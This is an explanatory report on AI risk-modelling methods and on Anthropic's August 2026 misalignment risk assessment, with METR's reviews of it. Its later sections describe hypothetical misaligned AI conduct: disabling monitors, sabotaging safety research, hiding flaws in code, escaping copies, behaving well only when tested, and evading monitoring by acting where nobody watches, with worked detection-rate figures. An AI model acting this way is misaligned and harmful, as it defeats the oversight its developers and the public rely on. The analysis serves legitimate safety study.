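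These definitions would apply differently to OpenAI's two agents. Disabling a monitor is not a rogue deployment, although it could make one easier. It could count as misalignment under Anthropic's definition, which includes tampering with an organisation's systems in a way that raises the risk of serious harm later. For it to count under the California definition, somebody would have to show how disabling the monitor could plausibly lead to a disaster.

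None of these assessments would include the hospital's missing first dose. That is reasonable for a developer trying to prevent catastrophes, but a finding of "low risk" is not evidence that a model's prescriptions are safe.

Even for catastrophes, developers often measure a model's capabilities rather than its risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that public attempts to estimate risk were largely limited to such measurements. A model's score on a hacking test does not show how many people would use the model to attack a power company, or how well the company would defend itself. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate.

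### A search by capability, knowledge, access and impact

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. They propose a systematic search instead, based on four kinds of "aspect":

- capabilities, the tasks a system can perform
- domain knowledge, such as pharmacology
- affordances, the actions its surroundings allow, such as sending an order to a pharmacy
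- impact domains, the areas of life in which harm could occur

The assessor examines each aspect by imagining it at its maximum while the others stay the same. For example, if the hospital's model had the affordance of sending orders directly to the pharmacy, no doctor would catch the missing first doses. The rate of harmful omissions would rise from 50 to 200 per 100,000 prescriptions, even though the model would be no worse at drafting.

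Next, the assessor considers harm from both incompetence and competence. The model could leave out a dose because it misread the notes, or it could explain an incomplete course of treatment so persuasively that the doctor stops checking. The assessor then looks for aspects that make each other more dangerous, and traces the pathways between the system and the harm in both directions.

The assessor gives each pathway a likelihood band and a severity band, and records the evidence and assumptions behind them. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. Each band often spans a factor of ten. With bands of 1 to 10 and 10 to 100 errors per 100,000, the hospital's rates of 5 and 55 would fall in different bands, but rates of 12 and 90 would fall in the same one.

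Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over detail, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This suits a general-purpose model better than Khlaaf's approach of assessing one intended use at a time, because the search starts from what the system could do. However, the four categories would not lead an assessor to consider that some antibiotics need a larger first dose, so someone with medical knowledge would still have to think of it.

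The method also doesn't guarantee that two teams would find the same pathways. The two English hospital groups divided their process into similar steps and still produced very different lists. A record of assumptions would at least help the teams see why they disagreed. For failures nobody can foresee, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer in the estimate, like the margin for unknown risks in spacecraft, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to base its size on.

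### Estimating a chain of steps

Scenario-based estimates go into more detail about fewer possibilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025. Assessors sort possible attacks by attacker, target and means, and choose representative scenarios. For each scenario they estimate how often somebody tries it, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much harm a success would cause:

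expected harm a year = attempts a year × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × harm per success

The assessors first fill in these figures from historical data to get a baseline for harm done without help from AI. They then ask experts how a model with a given test score would change each figure. Because the experts are uncertain, the assessors represent each answer as a range of possible values. A computer then repeatedly draws a value from each range and calculates the yearly harm, which gives a range of estimates.

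Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year at an attack with five steps, and a success costs the victim $10 million. If each step succeeds 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing all five is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243, or 0.24 per cent

That gives about one success every two years and an expected loss of $4.9 million a year. If each step has a 40 per cent chance of success, the overall chance is 1.02 per cent and the expected loss is $20.5 million a year, about four times as high. Yet few experts could confidently tell a 30 per cent chance from a 40 per cent one.

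AI can also change the other parts of the formula. A companion study of cyber attacks covers AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the probability that each step succeeds, and the harm done. If AI raised the step probabilities in the example from 0.3 to 0.4 and increased each of the other three factors by half, the expected loss would be about 14 times the original.

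The assumption of independence can matter even more. If the steps at 0.3 always succeed or fail together, the chance of completing the attack is 30 per cent. Perfect dependence is unrealistic, but a weaker form still has a large effect. Suppose there is a 1 in 4 chance that the AI model helping the attackers is strong enough to complete each step 90 per cent of the time, and that otherwise it manages each step only 10 per cent of the time. The average for each step is still 0.3:

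0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

| Assumption about the five steps | Chance that all succeed | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 each, independent | 0.24% | 0.5 |
| 0.4 each, independent | 1.02% | 2 |
| 0.3 each on average, with a strong or weak model | 14.8% | 30 |
| 0.3 each, all succeeding or failing together | 30% | 60 |

The figure of 30 successes a year averages over two very different possibilities. There would be about 118 a year if the model were strong and almost none if it were weak.

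Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume their quantities are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is likely to also be good at helping that software avoid detection. But estimating the dependencies takes a lot of work, because *n* quantities form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten quantities form 45 pairs, and there may be little evidence about any of them. A risk model with fewer steps may therefore be more reliable than a more detailed one.

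### Using a network to set a threshold

A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause directly. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect. The strong or weak model is a small example, with one cause (the model's strength) and five effects (the steps). *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which shares some authors with the workshop paper, proposes such networks. They also include defences, and the aim is to calculate whether a threat has crossed a level that should trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

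The network can also take account of new evidence. Suppose strong models pass a certain hacking test 80 per cent of the time and weak ones 10 per cent. If the attackers' model passes, Bayes' theorem raises the probability that it is strong from 25 per cent to

(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1) ≈ 0.73

The chance of a complete attack rises from 14.8 to about 43 per cent. If the developer had agreed to pause deployment above 20 per cent, it would now have to pause.

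That decision depends on how well the test separates strong models from weak ones. If weak models passed 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because the test questions had leaked into their training data, the same result would raise the estimated chance of an attack to only about 18 per cent, and deployment would continue. One disputed figure about a test could therefore determine whether the developer crosses a threshold that looks objective.

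Larger networks are harder to fill in. The table for an effect with three yes-or-no causes has 8 rows, while the table for an effect with ten has 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show defenders responding to an attack and attackers adapting in turn.

### Incomplete totals and reliable rankings

Jackson and colleagues based their paper partly on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. One of the main concerns was that if assessors model only a fraction of the possible scenarios, their estimate of the total risk may be a lower bound. The experts found no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, which has established lists of attack methods. The problem is worse for loss of control over AI, where there are no past disasters to learn from.

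A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but not that it is low enough. The hospital's 5 harmful errors per 100,000 prescriptions was a correct lower bound, but the true figure was 11 times as high. A total that omits some scenarios is a lower bound only if assessors have not overestimated the ones they included. If they overestimated the risk from one attack and omitted another, the two errors could offset each other and leave the total about right.

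The usual checks do little to reveal a missing scenario. Assessors can vary the inputs to see which ones change the result, but this tests only the scenarios already included. They can also compare parts of the risk model with experiments, such as trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers, but they can't compare the total risk estimate with a record of AI catastrophes, since the purpose of the estimate is to prevent them.

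Some assessors use language models in place of scarce human experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this can be circular, because the systems producing the estimates resemble those being assessed. If the simulated experts learned from the same published scenarios, they would probably share the same gaps.

The workshop's answer was to use several risk models and compare them. Two models might disagree widely about yearly damage but agree that one safeguard would prevent more harm than another. Jackson and colleagues argue that this agreement may matter more for decisions than an accurate estimate of total damage. The ASSURANCE experiment partly supports this argument, because most of its teams ranked the accidents similarly despite large differences in their estimates.

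Rankings can't show whether a system is safe enough, though, and different risk models can produce the same wrong ranking. Suppose a company is choosing between a second monitor that resembles the first and a stricter limit on what its agents can access. If ten risk models all assume that the two monitors fail independently, all ten could wrongly rank the second monitor above the stricter limit.

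### What counts as a hazard in a safety case

Many developers and researchers prefer safety cases to a single estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its conclusion depends on what its writers treat as the hazard. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors who want a manageable argument can end up choosing a context narrower than the one in which people will use the AI. Mylius applied STPA to a sketch of a frontier safety case and found causes that the sketch had not made explicit.

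Part of the dispute is whether a capability is itself a hazard. Developers' safety frameworks often set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as meaningful help with making a biological weapon. Thomas instead defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Under this definition, the ability to break into computers would not be a hazard by itself, but an agent with that ability, access to a hospital network and no working monitor would be.

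The two views lead to different safety cases. A developer that treats capability as the hazard can argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, but this argument no longer holds when the model improves. A developer that treats unmonitored access as the hazard must show that access is limited or that monitoring works, which could remain true of a stronger model. Capability thresholds do have a practical advantage, because developers can test a model before anyone has used it to cause harm.

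Touzet and colleagues object that safety cases aren't meant to search comprehensively for scenarios or estimate their likelihood, so they can't replace risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues see the two as complementary, with risk models supplying some of the evidence for the safety case's argument. This seems right, but the safety case then has the same gaps as the scenarios it relies on.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories that provide the most advanced models to both model and estimate "systemic risks". Measure 3.3, on modelling, calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. If one company modelled a risk as a chain of independent steps and another used a Bayesian network, a regulator could not tell whether a difference in their overall risk estimates came from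 the AI or from the method.

Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators require risk models that account for dependencies, have independent experts audit them, and compare the results with limits set in advance. They also suggest requiring firm guarantees against the worst outcomes, as other industries do. Aviation rules, for example, require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe. Such a guarantee is harder to give for an AI model whose behaviour nobody specified by hand.

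### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

These problems affect the conclusion of Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment. The assessment covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one, and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the 186-page document.

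The failure under assessment is a model using its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight pathways, arranged here by what the model would be interfering with:

- safety research, through a general lack of effort or targeted sabotage
- future models, through hidden weaknesses in code or corrupted training data
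- the company's control, through a copy that escapes or one that runs undetected inside
- outside institutions, namely other AI developers and major governments

In outline, the risk is a sum:

total risk = listed pathways + unlisted pathways + deliberately engineered misalignment

The middle term corresponds to the row that Kaplan and Garrick labelled "other". In a section of about two pages headed "Threat modeling is sufficient", Anthropic argues that this term is small, mainly on the grounds that the company searched carefully and found no further pathways. There is no agreed test for whether a list is sufficient, so readers can do little to check the argument except try to think of a ninth pathway.

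For the listed pathways, Anthropic separates misalignment it has already seen from misalignment it may have missed. The second kind could affect a model's behaviour in many situations or only in particular contexts. Much of the reasoning about all these cases depends on the premise that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight people use to evaluate and control a model. If models can't hide misbehaviour well, seeing little of it is good evidence that little exists.

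The table sets out the other claims, with Anthropic's main reason for each and the likely effect if models could act covertly.

| Anthropic's claim | Main reason | If models could act covertly |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment would do little harm | The known cases mostly look like excessive efforts to complete a task | The known cases might be only the ones that models failed to hide |
| Severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Neither earlier models nor alignment tests have shown it, and models deliberately trained to be misaligned showed it openly | A clean test record would be much weaker evidence |
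| Misalignment limited to certain contexts would do little expected harm | The evidence is similar but weaker, and a catastrophic plan would require too many successful steps | Models might wait for a suitable context and complete more of the steps |
| Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm | A misaligned model would probably act many times, and monitoring would catch at least one attempt | A model might act once, where nobody was watching |
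| The list of pathways is sufficient | A careful search found no others | New abilities could create new pathways |
| Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | It is difficult to do undetected, and few people would have a motive | A model altered in this way could help to conceal the alteration |

Anthropic considers its safeguards against pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. It is less confident in these than in its other safeguards, and relies more on such misalignment being rare.

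Invented figures show how strongly the argument about monitoring depends on the premise. Suppose monitoring covers half of a model's actions and recognises one in five of the bad ones it covers, so each bad action has a 10 per cent chance of detection. If the model acts 20 times and the chances are independent, the company will catch at least one attempt about 88 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

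A model that needs only one attempt has a 10 per cent chance of being caught. If it can work out which actions the company monitors and avoid them, the chance is close to zero however often it acts.

### What METR's review could check

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly light, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the models or safeguards themselves.

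Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact passages. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during that process. Reliance on a developer's own account is a more basic limit, because reviewers can then find a weak step in the reasoning but have little chance of discovering that a safeguard does not work as described.

Another part of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discloses such a failure. For eleven months, the company overlooked a gap in the programs, called classifiers, that look for dangerous requests or answers about chemical and biological weapons. The gap shows that the company can believe a safeguard is working when it isn't, though it doesn't show that monitoring for misalignment has a similar fault.

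### If the capability premise lapsed

An improvement in covert capabilities would weaken several of the claims at once, like a common-cause failure. Suppose the risk is the product of three invented probabilities: that a model has severe hidden misalignment, that it could carry out a catastrophic plan if nobody stopped it, and that the safeguards would miss the plan. An assessor who updated only the second, the capability estimate, would understate the change in risk.

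| | Hidden misalignment | Able to carry out the plan | Safeguards miss it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 5% | 5% | 20% | 0.05% |
| Only ability updated | 5% | 50% | 20% | 0.5% |
| All three updated | 20% | 50% | 80% | 8% |

The figure for hidden misalignment is higher because a more capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, which makes the tests behind the original 5 per cent less informative. The increase does not mean that greater ability makes a model's aims worse. Updating only the figure for ability raises the risk tenfold, while updating all three figures raises it 160-fold.

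Much of Anthropic's argument rests on the capability premise. Without it, Anthropic would need better evidence about its models' aims, or safeguards that work against a model trying to evade them. The risk could still be low, since a very capable model could be well aligned. Anthropic acknowledges much of this weakness in its argument, noting that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, may change suddenly as they grow, and may be more aware of being tested.

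The evidence since July concerns AI research, a related but different ability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR (2026) separately evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a "substantial step above" the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought full automation of AI research was unlikely, but was uncertain.

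Abilities such as planning and writing code would help a model both to do research and to deceive its monitors. Better research skills don't show that a model can deceive its monitors, but because of this overlap, a conclusion about the July models doesn't automatically apply to later ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If covert abilities also become harder to measure, the capability premise could become false before anyone notices.

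The workshop's participants proposed recording every assumption in a risk model, with the evidence for it and the confidence it deserves. They also proposed reviewing the risk model when that evidence changes substantially, for example after the release of a significantly more capable AI model. By that standard, the release of Mythos 5.2 justified testing the July premise again.
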